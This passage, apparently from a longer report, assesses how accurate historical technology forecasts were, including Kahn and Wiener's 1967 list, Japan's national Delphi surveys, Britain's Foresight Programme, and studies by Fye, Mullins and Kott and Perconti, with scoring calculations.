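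Three of the four items with the best marks concerned computers or communication: cheap high-capacity communication at every scale from local to worldwide, pervasive use of computers in business, and direct broadcasting from satellites to homes. The fourth was lasers for many purposes, such as measuring, cutting and welding. The communication item was impressively specific. It suggested the system might use "satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and light travelling through glass fibres now carries most long-distance traffic.

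Two of Kahn and Wiener's four worst forecasts were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years, so a single mistaken idea led to two misses. The other two were the use of nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power, and a missile defence that was cheap and reasonably effective.

The judges agreed most about plainly worded items, such as direct satellite broadcasting. They agreed least about vaguely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills. One judge could count almost any new exercise machine as fulfilling that forecast, while another could require something that changed how people train. The judges also differed greatly on how many of the hundred items had happened at all.

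Later graders of the same list also disagreed. Hines, the futurist who had found his own group's forecasts very accurate, checked the hundred items because Albright's result surprised him. Grading strictly, he judged that 49 per cent had clearly happened by the end of the century and another 25 per cent were close. Rantanen (2007), writing about how to improve technology forecasts, counted only about twenty successes, including cheap home video recording. He may have required a closer match than Hines did. Hostility to forecasting does not explain his low count, because he was arguing that old forecasts could be remarkably accurate.

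How well a forecast scores also depends on when it is marked. Management Today's *Back to the future again* (1989) examined Kahn and Wiener's forecast that computerised design and automated production would make one-off items inexpensive. The world then had perhaps 300 flexible manufacturing systems, most of them making engines. The reviewer was more impressed by Kahn's forecasts on crime and security, which included genetic identification of criminals and electronic bracelets for offenders confined to their homes. Albright's judges marked defence no higher than 50 per cent, but a reader who remembers the bracelets but not the missile defence could easily rate the list more highly.

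### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Kahn and Wiener had called their forecasts "very likely", so a hit rate of 45 per cent is low, though it would be respectable for a list of long shots. They wrote that for each forecast "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, and that they would probably accept 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates themselves.

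Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. If so, they were badly overconfident, more so than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions. When such people say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a medium or hard question, they tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of happening, not that they were certain. Muehlhauser suggests that "great likelihood" might mean anything from 65 to 90 per cent. On that reading, they should have expected about 59 to 86 successes from the items they agreed with, plus a few from the rest. Albright's judges found about 45, so this milder reading reduces the error but does not remove it.

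Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because a second list follows the first, with 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener thought "substantially less likely" to be achieved by 2000. They described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between five to one against and five to one on, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought every item on the first list was more likely than every item on the second, they must have given each of the hundred items on the first list a probability above 83 per cent.

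That step relies heavily on a casual phrase. Kahn and Wiener may only have meant that items on the first list were generally more likely than those on the second, with some overlap. Even then, they gave items in the middle of the second list a 50 per cent chance, so they must have put the typical item on the first list well above that. The second list is strong evidence that they regarded the hundred innovations as more than mere possibilities, but it does not prove that they were 90 per cent sure of each one.

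The Brier score, in which lower is better, gives an idea of what such confidence would have cost them. Give every item a probability of 90 per cent and let 45 per cent of them come true. The score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.0045 + 0.4455 = 0.45.

Even the mildest reading of the forecasts, which assigns every item a probability of 65 per cent, gives a score of 0.29. This is worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50 per cent to every item.

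A forecaster who always says 90 per cent scores 0.81 − 0.8h, where h is the hit rate, and so does better than 0.25 only if more than 70 per cent of the forecasts come true. Kahn and Wiener would have scored 0.17 in computers and communication, where about 80 per cent of their forecasts were correct, and 0.41 or worse in every other field. They would have scored badly mainly because they were as sure about hibernation and missile defence as they were about computers.

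The result also depends on who marks the forecasts. If Hines's close calls counted as full successes, the hit rate would be 74 per cent and the score 0.22, slightly better than giving every forecast a 50 per cent chance. But Hines did not count them that way, and 74 per cent is still below 90 per cent.

The list also lacks a baseline. Muehlhauser points out that there is no poll from 1967 in which other experts judged the same hundred items. Without one, there is much stronger evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident than that they were skilled or unskilled at forecasting.

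### Company forecasts of the same period

Companies made similar forecasts. Helmer credits studies by RAND and by TRW, an American aerospace and electronics company, with much of the early impetus for futures research. TRW's 1966 study is known as Probe. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor in New York, included it with Kahn and Wiener's book and dozens of other sources in *Megamistakes*, his 1989 book about failed technology forecasts. He found that only about 20 per cent of the forecasts in the whole collection were accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, so the rate for Probe alone may be different.

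Schnaars's figure is less than half of Albright's, but the two men judged different things at different times. Many of the forecasts Schnaars assessed were about markets, and a product can work and still fail to sell. He was also writing eleven years before 2000, when some of the forecasts still had time to come true. The Christian Science Monitor's review lists picture telephones and interactive television among the things that never became widespread. Even in 1989, Management Today objected that several forecasts Schnaars dismissed, including carbon fibre and shopping from home, were starting to look plausible again. Video calls and online shopping are now ordinary, but they were still failures for anyone who had invested in them expecting a market by the 1980s.

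Schnaars also wrote that the experts of the 1960s were nearly unanimous and found it hard to escape the mood of their time. The space programme encouraged people to think that enough money and effort would achieve any technical goal. RAND's panels and Kahn and Wiener made some of the same mistakes. Both expected effective defences against long-range missiles and took seriously the idea of putting people into a very long sleep. The agreement between these two large studies was weaker evidence than it might have looked to a planner in 1967, because Kahn had started his career at RAND and both groups were reading much the same news about rockets and reactors.

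## How accurate were the large government expert surveys in Japan and Britain?

Japan routinely reviews its old forecasts, whereas Gordon's review of the RAND survey was a brief look back by one of its organisers. The Japanese government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. Starting with the fifth, published in 1992, the organisers have assessed earlier surveys each time they run a new one. The first five surveys contain 4,320 forecast statements, which the organisers call topics, so the Japanese record is far larger than either of the American ones.

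About 70 per cent of those topics had come true at least in part by the end of 2009, according to Yokoo (2011) in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* However, only 10 per cent of the topics in the 1992 survey had come true in full.

### How a topic gets its date and its mark

The 1992 survey was the first run by NISTEP, the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy. Its report, *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, describes 1,149 topics in 16 fields, from materials to lifestyle. NISTEP approached 3,334 people, of whom 2,781 answered the first questionnaire and 2,385 the second. Companies and universities each supplied a little over a third of the final group. Respondents rated each topic's importance and estimated when it would come true, and the median date became the forecast.

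Most topics end by naming the stage the technology should reach: explanation of a mechanism, development, practical use or widespread use. Anyone checking the forecast later therefore knows whether a prototype is enough. One 1992 topic was the "development" of a portable or implanted artificial kidney, with a median forecast of 2005, so it can be judged without counting how many patients have one. By the eleventh survey, according to NISTEP's 2018 slides, the organisers were asking for two dates: when the technology would first work somewhere in the world, and when Japanese society would be using it. Respondents could also answer "never" or "don't know".

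The second round of questions changes the answers less than it did in the RAND survey of 1964. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that it moved the median date for about a fifth of the topics in the 2015 survey, usually to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half the topics.

For the 2009 marking, twelve panels of experts agreed on one of three marks for each topic: fully realised, partially realised or not realised. "Partially realised" could mean either that only some of what the topic described had happened, or that the topic was badly worded and had come true on some readings but not on others.

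The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because the actual year was often hard to establish. A technology forecast for 1980 that arrived in 2005 would count as a success. The organisers' committees wrote the topics and the thousands of respondents mainly supplied the dates, so the 70 per cent figure measures the committees' choice of topics much more than the respondents' estimates.

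Yokoo argues that 70 per cent is a good result because the organisers included some deliberately ambitious topics and some that could not all come true. This is reasonable, but there is no baseline for how many topics an informed outsider would have expected to come true.

### Did the surveys get worse?

The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body that has worked on the surveys, compared the marks each survey received about 20 years after it took place. The first five columns below come from the institute's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* or follow directly from it, and the last counts each partial success as half a success.

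| Survey | Fully realised (%) | Partially realised (%) | Not realised (%) | Full or partial (%) | Score with half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 64 | 46 |
| 1977 | 21 | 63 | 16 | 84 | 52.5 |
| 1982 | 20 | 51 | 29 | 71 | 45.5 |
| 1987 | 16 | 55 | 29 | 71 | 43.5 |
| 1992 | 10 | 58 | 32 | 68 | 39 |

The share of forecasts that were fully realised fell by almost two-thirds between the first survey and the fifth. If partly realised forecasts also count as successes, the fifth survey did slightly better than the first, and the 1977 survey did much better than the others. But the 1977 survey did worse than the 1971 survey if only fully realised forecasts count.

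The marks are not strictly comparable. For the first assessment, NISTEP marked 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. It appears to have kept every topic with a forecast date before 1991, and added later ones only if they had already come true. If so, none of the 114 omitted topics had happened, and counting them as unrealised would cut the combined rate from 64 to about 53 per cent and the fully realised share from 28 to about 23 per cent.

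The assessment of the 1992 survey included topics that were not yet due. In the life sciences alone, 46 had forecast dates of 2010 or later. On the same basis, the share of full successes fell from about 23 to 10 per cent, which is a smaller fall but still a large one.

The mix of topics had also changed. The Institute for Future Engineering classed 24.2 per cent of the 1971 topics as short-term forecasts, but only 1.7 per cent of the 1992 topics. Short-term forecasts are usually easier, and Yokoo confirms that topics with early dates came true more often. But this change cannot easily explain the whole fall in the fully realised share, from 28 to 10 per cent. For it to do so, about 89 per cent of short-term topics and about 9 per cent of the rest would have to come true in full. At those rates, 34 per cent of topics in the 1977 survey, which had the most short-term topics, should have been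 fully realised, but only 21 per cent were.

The share of topics about widespread use also rose, from 19 per cent in the 1971 survey to 27 per cent in 1992. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that these topics are harder to judge, because use depends on social conditions, and that panels often marked them as partly realised. Topics about explaining a natural mechanism rose from 1 to 6 per cent. On a topic such as how human memory works, a panel could easily find that scientists had explained part of the mechanism, but hardly ever all of it.

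So although fewer of the later topics had fully come true after 20 years, this decline is poor evidence that Japanese experts became worse forecasters. The institute even suggests that the 1992 survey's successes were of higher quality, because respondents had rated them as important, whereas many of the important topics from 1971 remained unrealised.

Yokoo found that the fully realised share of a survey keeps rising as the years pass, which means that many partly realised predictions are still progressing. The share not realised even in part stays at about 30 per cent, and predictions that have failed completely after 20 years mostly remain failures.

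### Fields, and the reasons for failure

The fields that look most predictable also depend on whether partial successes count. The environment, safety, health and the life sciences have the best results if they do. Information and communications technology scores high when only full successes count, as computing did in Albright's assessment of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Energy and transport did badly.

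The panels recorded a reason for each failure. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and the panels gave it for more than 75 per cent of the unrealised topics in medicine and health. High cost was also important in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. Social problems and weak demand mattered more in the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had more topics about society.

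In communications, by contrast, another technology had taken the predicted one's place in about 30 per cent of the unrealised topics from 1987 and 1992, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article (2010). The English translation gives this figure as if it covered all fields. In 1992 the experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004. They also expected cars to have navigation devices that used an optical-fibre gyrocompass. Drivers did get electronic navigation, but it mostly used satellites.

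Some of the reasons the panels recorded for failed forecasts are doubtful. The 1987 survey predicted that electronic newspapers would be in wide use by 2001, broadcast to homes and scrambled to protect subscriptions. The panels blamed low demand for the failure, but many people were reading newspapers on the web by then, so replacement by another technology seems a better explanation.

Other topics reappeared in survey after survey with a later forecast date each time. For preventing the spread of cancer within the body, the date was 1993 in the 1977 survey, 1999 or 2003 in the 1982 survey (the same topic appeared in two fields), and 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. Experts in the 2010 survey expected a suitable drug to be developed in 2023 and used in society in 2032. Each time, the technology was expected to be roughly 15 to 20 years away. The forecast date for city-wide traffic control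 also moved later, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

The experts were sometimes too cautious. In 1971 their median date for cloning laboratory animals from body cells was 2000. The 1997 survey asked when cloning livestock from body cells would be practical, and the experts answered 2015. Just after they replied, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. The forecast was less wrong than it looks, because practical use comes later than a first success. Yokoo argues that a median hides a far-sighted minority, which makes the method weak at anticipating breakthroughs. The experts of 1992 expected the full sequence of human DNA in 2010, but the Human Genome Project finished its work in 2003. The same experts were much too hopeful about space, expecting a permanently staffed base on the Moon by 2015.

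According to the 2009 marking, 29 of the 46 late-dated life-science topics had already come true at least partly, compared with only one or two each in energy and space. Yokoo concludes that it is risky to assume progress in the life sciences must take a long time.

The evidence for early success is weaker than these numbers suggest. Yokoo lists 13 topics from all fields as having come true more than five years early, but the panels had marked all of them only "partially realised". One was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process, which the experts had expected in 2017. Another was that human effort would help to bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. The planet was warming in 2009, so that panel was presumably giving credit for progress in renewable energy. If panels could apply "partially realised" that loosely, a combined rate of 70 per cent includes many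 topics that most readers would not accept as having come true.

### The surveys of the 1990s

NISTEP published its next large assessment in Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023). The Institute for Future Engineering did the preparatory work and described it in its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). The assessment covered 1,596 topics. Of these, 1,065 were in the 2001 survey, another 384 appeared only in the 1997 survey, and 147 were topics from the 1992 survey that the 2009 panels had marked as unrealised.

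The institute's staff first searched press releases and news reports for evidence on each topic. When that evidence was inconclusive, they sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. Specialists then reviewed the marks in meetings and interviews. The staff also separated three kinds of partial success: only some of the items listed in a topic had happened, the topic had come true to some degree but its definition was unclear, or the technology had arrived only in part. This is an improvement on 2009 because readers can see whether a mark reflects what happened or how the topic was worded.

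About 70 per cent of the topics, including the 147 leftovers, came true fully or partly, which is close to the rates for the earlier surveys. The leftovers complicate the comparison because they had already failed to come true once. If none of them had come true by 2022, the rate for the other topics would be about 77 per cent; if all of them had, about 67 per cent. The way committees write topics and the breadth of "partially" may explain the stable rate over fifty years as much as any constant skill in forecasting does.

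### How the surveys treated artificial intelligence

In a Japanese conference paper, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the roughly 10,000 topics in all twelve Japanese surveys for "AI" and the Japanese term for artificial intelligence, and found 122 matches. These topics give a rare view of how a group of experts thought about AI over several decades.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
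|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics naming AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to the waves of enthusiasm for AI that began around 1980 and 2010. Committees choose topics a few years before publication, so the surveys lag behind each wave. The 2010 survey had no topic that named AI, only two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. A policymaker guided by the number of topics would have lost interest in AI shortly before that advance.

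The search misses some relevant topics. In the 1997 survey, experts forecast that by 2013 software would be able to beat the champion of professional shogi, a Japanese board game related to chess. NISTEP's slides list this among the AI forecasts, but a search for the term would miss it because the topic mentions only "software". A program called Ponanza beat the reigning champion in 2017, so the forecast, made 16 years ahead, was four years too early.

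Kishimoto and Tomizawa counted and grouped the topics but did not assess their accuracy, though some can be checked. Experts in the 1987 survey expected AI teaching systems with the knowledge of veteran teachers to be in widespread use by 2000, which was more than twenty years too early. Those in the 1992 survey expected a telephone that could interpret between English and Japanese in real time by 2008. Such mobile services reached the Japanese public in the following decade.

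The importance ratings may be more revealing than the dates. Among the early AI topics, respondents rated robots for work in space at 90 in 1987 and systems for safe take-off and landing at 89. A workstation that could stand in for a secretary got 61, then 53 when the topic returned in 1992. An AI that would advise families at home got 30. The AI topics of 2019 and 2025, which include diagnosis, drug development and stopping the spread of disinformation, are more practical and specific and generally have higher ratings.

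### Britain's Technology Foresight Programme

Britain launched its programme in 1994. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), from the German technology assessment institute ITAS, traces it partly to a review of foreign foresight exercises that Ben Martin and John Irvine carried out for the government in 1984. The programme had 15 panels, each for a different part of the economy. The organisers asked experts to nominate other experts, held workshops and ran a large Delphi survey.

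Many of the British statements contained a number, so they are easier to check than most of the Japanese ones. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Den teknologiske udviklings mulige miljøkonsekvenser* reproduces a list of them, including forecasts that more than half of Britain's home telephone users would also be connected to mobile networks and that better communications would "facilitate location-independent working" for at least 40 per cent of the working population. Britain passed the first threshold in the early 2000s. The second is harder to judge because of the word "facilitate". The technology could arguably support that much remote work years before people first did it on that scale, in the pandemic of 2020.

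Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, separately assessed the experts' estimates. Any such assessment has to allow for the experts' own interests, because they may have had a motive to give early dates for their own fields. The programme's aims included setting priorities for public research, and a field that seems close to success is easier to fund than one that seems decades away. RAND's 1964 respondents had no comparable funding at stake.

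Promotion would be hard to tell apart from honest error, however, because both would produce dates that are too early. Specialists may know how a device works and still underestimate how long firms and customers will take to adopt it. Comparing topics that would attract public money with similar ones that would not could help separate the two explanations. If the specialists' dates were equally early for both groups, promotion would be a less convincing explanation.

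Respondents to the Japanese survey state their level of expertise on every topic, which provides some of the data for a related test. Researchers could check whether the people who know a field best give earlier dates than those who know it less well, and which group's dates turn out to be more accurate. In its 2005 survey, NISTEP adjusted for expertise as a possible source of bias when experts judged the future impact of different areas of science.

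The British organisers also worked in a hurry. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, complained that very tight timetables had pushed panels to draw conclusions before fully analysing the data. It also thought the panels had done too little work on alternative scenarios. Haste can make estimates careless, but it would not by itself bias them towards early dates.

As well as making accurate forecasts, the programme aimed to improve networks between researchers, companies and government. According to a note from the UK Parliament, this was a primary objective, and there was wide agreement that the programme had achieved real success in it. The organisers of Britain's second round of foresight put more weight on encouraging people to think about the future and did not include a Delphi survey.

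## Why do studies of long-range forecasts report accuracy from 14% to 76%?

The Japanese panels gave full or partial marks to about 70 per cent of their topics, regardless of when each thing had happened. Researchers elsewhere have marked long-range forecasts under other rules, some stricter about dates and some more lenient about what has to exist for a forecast to count as correct. One study reported a success rate of 14 per cent for forecasts more than ten years ahead, and another an average accuracy of 76 per cent. Much of the gap comes from the marking rules and the choice of forecasts, so neither figure alone is a sound reason to dismiss long-range technology forecasts or to plan a research budget around them.

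### Getting the year right as well as the event

The 14% figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested nine possible influences on accuracy. The study grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. It counted a forecast as right only if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted year.

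A forecast made in 1980 about the year 2000 has a horizon of 20 years. A 30 per cent margin is six years, so the forecast counts as correct only if the technology arrives between 1994 and 2006. Arrival in 1992 or 2007 would be a miss, even though a planner who had relied on the forecast might welcome the earlier date.

Under this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allows a 20-year forecast to be six years out and a five-year forecast only a year and a half. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14 per cent covers only horizons of about 11 to 20 years. It is not direct evidence about longer forecasts, such as those RAND's panels made in 1964 for 2000.

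The rule also affects which methods look best. Forecasts based on numerical data had the highest success rate, but expert forecasts predicted the largest number of events that eventually happened, whether or not they happened on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If the study had ignored dates, as the Japanese panels did, expert forecasts might have scored highest.

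### Mullins's longer horizons

In a later study for Open Philanthropy, Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, applied the same 30 per cent rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead. Of the 435 forecasts she could verify, 152 were right, or 35 per cent. For technology forecasts alone the figure was 37 per cent, far above the 14 per cent in the earlier study.

The choice of documents could easily account for that difference. Even within Mullins's study, 19 of 28 forecasts (68 per cent) from NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded, compared with about one in six from the 1964 RAND survey. The documents also mixed easy forecasts with very hard ones, and each counted as one forecast. For example, another NASA report correctly forecast that the American space programme would collect more data in space after 1975 than it had in 1974, but wrongly forecast that by 2000 large crews in space could have life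 support that recycled everything.

Mullins found no decline in accuracy as the horizon lengthened, but this is partly because the permitted error grows with the horizon. Her own formula for a random guess makes the problem visible. She assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, a period she got by adding the longest horizon in the data, 36 years, to the largest error, 23 years. For a horizon of t years, the chance that the event falls within the permitted range is then

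P = (1 + 2 × 0.3 × t) / 59.

Mullins averaged this over horizons from 1 to 36 years and got 21 per cent, which she used as the standard for every forecast. But none of her forecasts looked less than ten years ahead. If the formula is applied to each group separately, the picture changes:

| Horizon | Forecasts that succeeded | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
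| 11–20 years | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 23–38% |

At ten years, the forecasters did almost three times as well as guessing. Beyond 20 years, they did somewhat better than guessing at best, and at the longest horizons they may have had no advantage. So their skill probably declined, and the wider range of acceptable years hid the decline.

The formula is crude, which may be why Muehlhauser was unconvinced by it. It assumes that every event will happen within the 59 years, but many of the forecast events had not happened by 2018, so a real guesser would do worse than the formula predicts. Mullins also judged forecasts that gave a range of dates by that range instead of by the 30 per cent rule. The table is therefore better evidence that skill varies than it is for any particular level of skill.

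Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat a random guess, but her test does not establish this. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether the data ruled this out. With few forecasts, the data will seldom rule it out, even for a poor method. Expert forecasts passed even though they succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. The conclusion is much better supported for extrapolating numerical trends, which succeeded 49 per cent of the time.

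That difference between trend and expert forecasts is large, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey. One panel's enthusiasm for space and automation could have produced the result, so it is not good evidence about experts in general. Many of the trend forecasts were also about the growth of cities, which changes more steadily than technology does.

Mullins also recorded whether each event happened at all, so her forecasts can be scored with and without regard to the date. For her statistical tests she set aside 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years. In one of these, RAND's panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Of the remaining 423 forecasts, 36 per cent succeeded under the 30 per cent rule, but 56 per cent described something that had happened by the time of the study.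 Ignoring the date therefore adds 20 percentage points to the score.

### Eighty-one forecasts of warfare in 2020

The 76 per cent figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, a study by the US Army Research Laboratory's chief scientist, Alexander Kott, and its director, Philip Perconti. They wanted to know whether forecasts could help the army plan research decades ahead. They chose five texts, published between 1991 and 2000, that described warfare in 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an army study project, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer.

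From these they took 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior army scientists, working independently, marked the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments. Marks ranged from 0 for no credit to 1 for full credit, with partial credit allowed, but most were 0 or 1.

Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if the technology had reached readiness level 8 by 2020, which means that a complete system had passed its tests. Being on sale or in trial use in any technologically developed country was also enough. They did not require level 9, proven use in real missions, because that depends on whether there is a war. This sensibly separates capability from adoption, but it is an easier standard to meet than widespread use.

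The army study's criterion is also much more lenient than Fye and colleagues' 30 per cent rule towards technologies that arrive early. For example, one statement from Peters's 1991 novel was that drones would serve as scouts. American forces had already used drones for reconnaissance in the Gulf War early that year. The statement is true by the army study's criterion, but it would be a miss under the 30 per cent rule because the first use would have had to fall between about 2011 and 2029.

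When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing mark instead of the average, and gave extra weight to clear published evidence and to the judges who knew the subject best. For example, six judges gave half marks to a statement that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and a seventh gave it zero. The average is 0.43, but the prevailing mark is 0.5.

That small difference can matter. Kott and Perconti calculated three figures from the same data. The average mark for all 81 statements was 0.76. If every statement with a mark of at least 0.5 counts as correct, the figure is 66 out of 81, or 0.81. Seven of those 66 had a mark of exactly 0.5, and without them the figure would be 0.73. The highest figure, 0.89, is the share of statements that pointed to a research area with significant progress and continuing active investment.

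The last of these doesn't really measure accuracy. RAND's panel expected fusion power by 1986, and that forecast would pass the same test today because researchers have made progress and governments still fund the work. Armies also decide which military research to fund, so a forecast may have persuaded them to invest in an idea, or the forecaster may have known what they already planned to fund.

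The average of 0.76 is more meaningful, but it has weaknesses. Kott and Perconti deleted the forecasters' hedges, so "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" became a plain statement that the technology would be available. This probably lowered the score, since the forecasters had described some of the technologies that failed to arrive only as possibilities. It also means that 76 per cent is the share of the technologies mentioned that arrived, not a measure of how well the forecasters judged their chances. Mullins, by contrast, left out hedged statements.

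Kott and Perconti also excluded vague claims and texts with too little technical detail. Their example of a vague claim is the "growing role of information", which most judges would surely have marked as true, so excluding such claims may not have raised the score. But it did limit the result to forecasters who were willing to be specific, and they may have known more about the technology.

The judges also marked the forecasts two years early, since the study came out in 2018. Technologies that were still missing had two more years to arrive. But some of O'Hanlon's forecasts were negative, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, and those could still fail in that time. The early marking probably had only a small effect on the total.

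The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem. One of the 81 statements is that computers will be widely used on the battlefield, which few people in the late 1990s would have doubted. Kott and Perconti note that a major American weapons programme can take about two decades to get from concept to first use. If so, many of the systems of 2020 were already in development when O'Hanlon and the others were writing, and a well-informed observer could have listed them. Such a list is useful to a planner, but making it takes less foresight than predicting something nobody has started to build.

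The study doesn't count technologies that the forecasts missed either, although Kott and Perconti call failing to forecast a technology "just as serious" as forecasting one that never appears. For this reason alone, the 76 per cent figure cannot support their broader claim that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending.

### The mental health scenarios of 1981

Kott and Perconti found support for their result in a much smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), which revisited 18 scenarios from 1981 about mental health care. The forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) were right.

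With only 18 predictions, luck could have played a large part. The chance of getting at least 13 right by tossing a coin is

(8,568 + 3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 262,144 ≈ 0.048,

where the top line counts the ways to get 13, 14 and so on up to 18 right, and the bottom line is 2¹⁸, the number of possible results. So coin-tossing would match or beat the forecasters about 5 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 47 to 90 per cent, which is wide enough to be compatible with almost anything from chance to excellence.

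Coin-flipping may also be too low a baseline, because many proposed changes never happen. If all five errors were changes that the forecasters expected but that did not occur, then only four of the 18 scenarios came true. Predicting "no change" every time would have been right in 14 cases, one more than the forecasters got.

A related study makes errors of this kind more plausible. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, returned to a 1987 survey in which 50 professionals predicted whether 31 possible developments in the treatment of people with cognitive problems would happen. About 80 per cent of these predictions were right, a result that random guessing would be very unlikely to produce. But the professionals had a significant bias towards false positives, too often expecting changes that did not happen.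 Parente had also run the original survey, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent, although it used national databases and the opinions of 12 other professionals.

### Which comparisons are fair?

Kott and Perconti describe their 76 per cent accuracy as far higher than the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found. This comparison is unfair because a technology that arrived ten years early could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. The studies' time horizons also hardly overlap, since the army's forecasts were for about 20 to 29 years ahead and Fye and colleagues had removed almost all forecasts that long.

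The difference in dating rules does not explain the whole gap. Even when Mullins's forecasts are counted as correct if the event happened at any time, their success rate rises only to 56 per cent, 20 points short of the army's figure. The rest of the gap could come from the subject matter, the readiness criterion or the selection of sources. Many of Mullins's forecasts gave exact figures for populations or economies, which are easier to get wrong than a statement that a certain kind of weapon will exist. Nearly half of the army's statements concerned sensing, networks and other information technologies, which scored better than the rest.

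Albright's review of Kahn and Wiener, where about 45 per cent of the items passed, is a fairer comparison for the army study. Both studies used expert judges to decide whether technologies had appeared by a fixed year, and both covered horizons of 20 years or more. But Albright's judges also rated the quality of each prediction, and Kahn and Wiener covered far more than weapons. The 72 per cent for mental health looks closer to the army's result, but it comes from only 18 predictions, too few to confirm anything, and half of them were that something would not happen.

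Comparisons within one study are much better evidence than comparisons of headline percentages from different studies, because the same people applied the same rule throughout. The fall in accuracy from 38 or 39 per cent to 14 per cent in the work of Fye and colleagues is therefore good evidence that dates become harder to predict beyond ten years. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that the firm behind that work also found short-term forecasts more accurate in a larger set of 2,092. These comparisons can still mislead if the short-term and long-term forecasts concern different subjects.

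Kott and Perconti published all 81 of their statements, so someone could record the year each technology first met their criterion and then apply the 30 per cent rule. The difference between the resulting score and the army's 76 per cent would show how much of the 76 per cent depends on ignoring early arrivals.

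## How did scenarios written for governments and companies from the 1970s to the 1990s fare?

Some foresight exercises tried to describe a whole society, not just its inventions, because energy prices, politics and habits all affect how people use technology. A Dutch government council did this in 1977, American consultants and the magazine *Wired* did it in the 1990s, and the oil company Shell has done it repeatedly since the early 1970s. These exercises are harder to score than lists of inventions, and only Shell's left good evidence that they changed anyone's decisions.

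### The Dutch study of 1977

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy set out to describe Dutch society up to 2000. Its experts wrote background studies on subjects including energy, traffic, crime and leisure. The council first hoped to combine these studies in a single model, but gave up because the subjects were linked in too many ways. Instead it assumed a future without surprises and looked for bottlenecks, points where existing trends would cause trouble.

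Economic growth stalled during the work, so the council described two possible futures instead of one. Variant A assumed continued growth, while Variant B assumed a gradual decline to zero growth, an idea that owed much to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome. The council meant the two variants as the upper and lower limits of what was plausible.

Some 25 years later, *The future revisited* (van der Duin, Hazeu and colleagues, 2005) compared the background studies with events. It found the economic estimates respectable, with the outcome closer to variant A. The experts' oil price forecast was far too high, probably because OPEC looked so powerful just after the oil crisis. They overlooked that high prices would encourage new sources of energy and more economical use, which would weaken OPEC.

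The results for travel were mixed. Variant A projected too much driving and too little public transport, while variant B projected no more cars in 2000 than in 1972. Actual total travel in 2000 was about halfway between the two variants, which looks like a good result for the range.

It was partly luck, because the council had also underestimated the population of 2000 by about 10 per cent. In an invented example, variant A gives 120 units of travel, variant B gives 80, and the outcome is 100, halfway between them. With the right population, the variants would give about 133 and 89, and the outcome would be only a quarter of the way up from B to A. The council had expected too few people and, at least in variant A, too much travel per person, and these errors partly cancelled out.

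The study contains little on technology. It covered computers and telecommunications in the same background study as the mass media, whereas Van der Duin and colleagues write that technology, migration and security would probably each get their own today. The health study considered the size of the future population but not its age, so it missed the effect of ageing on the demand for care. But the council put climate change on the Dutch agenda in 1977, which may have been more useful than an accurate forecast of car ownership.

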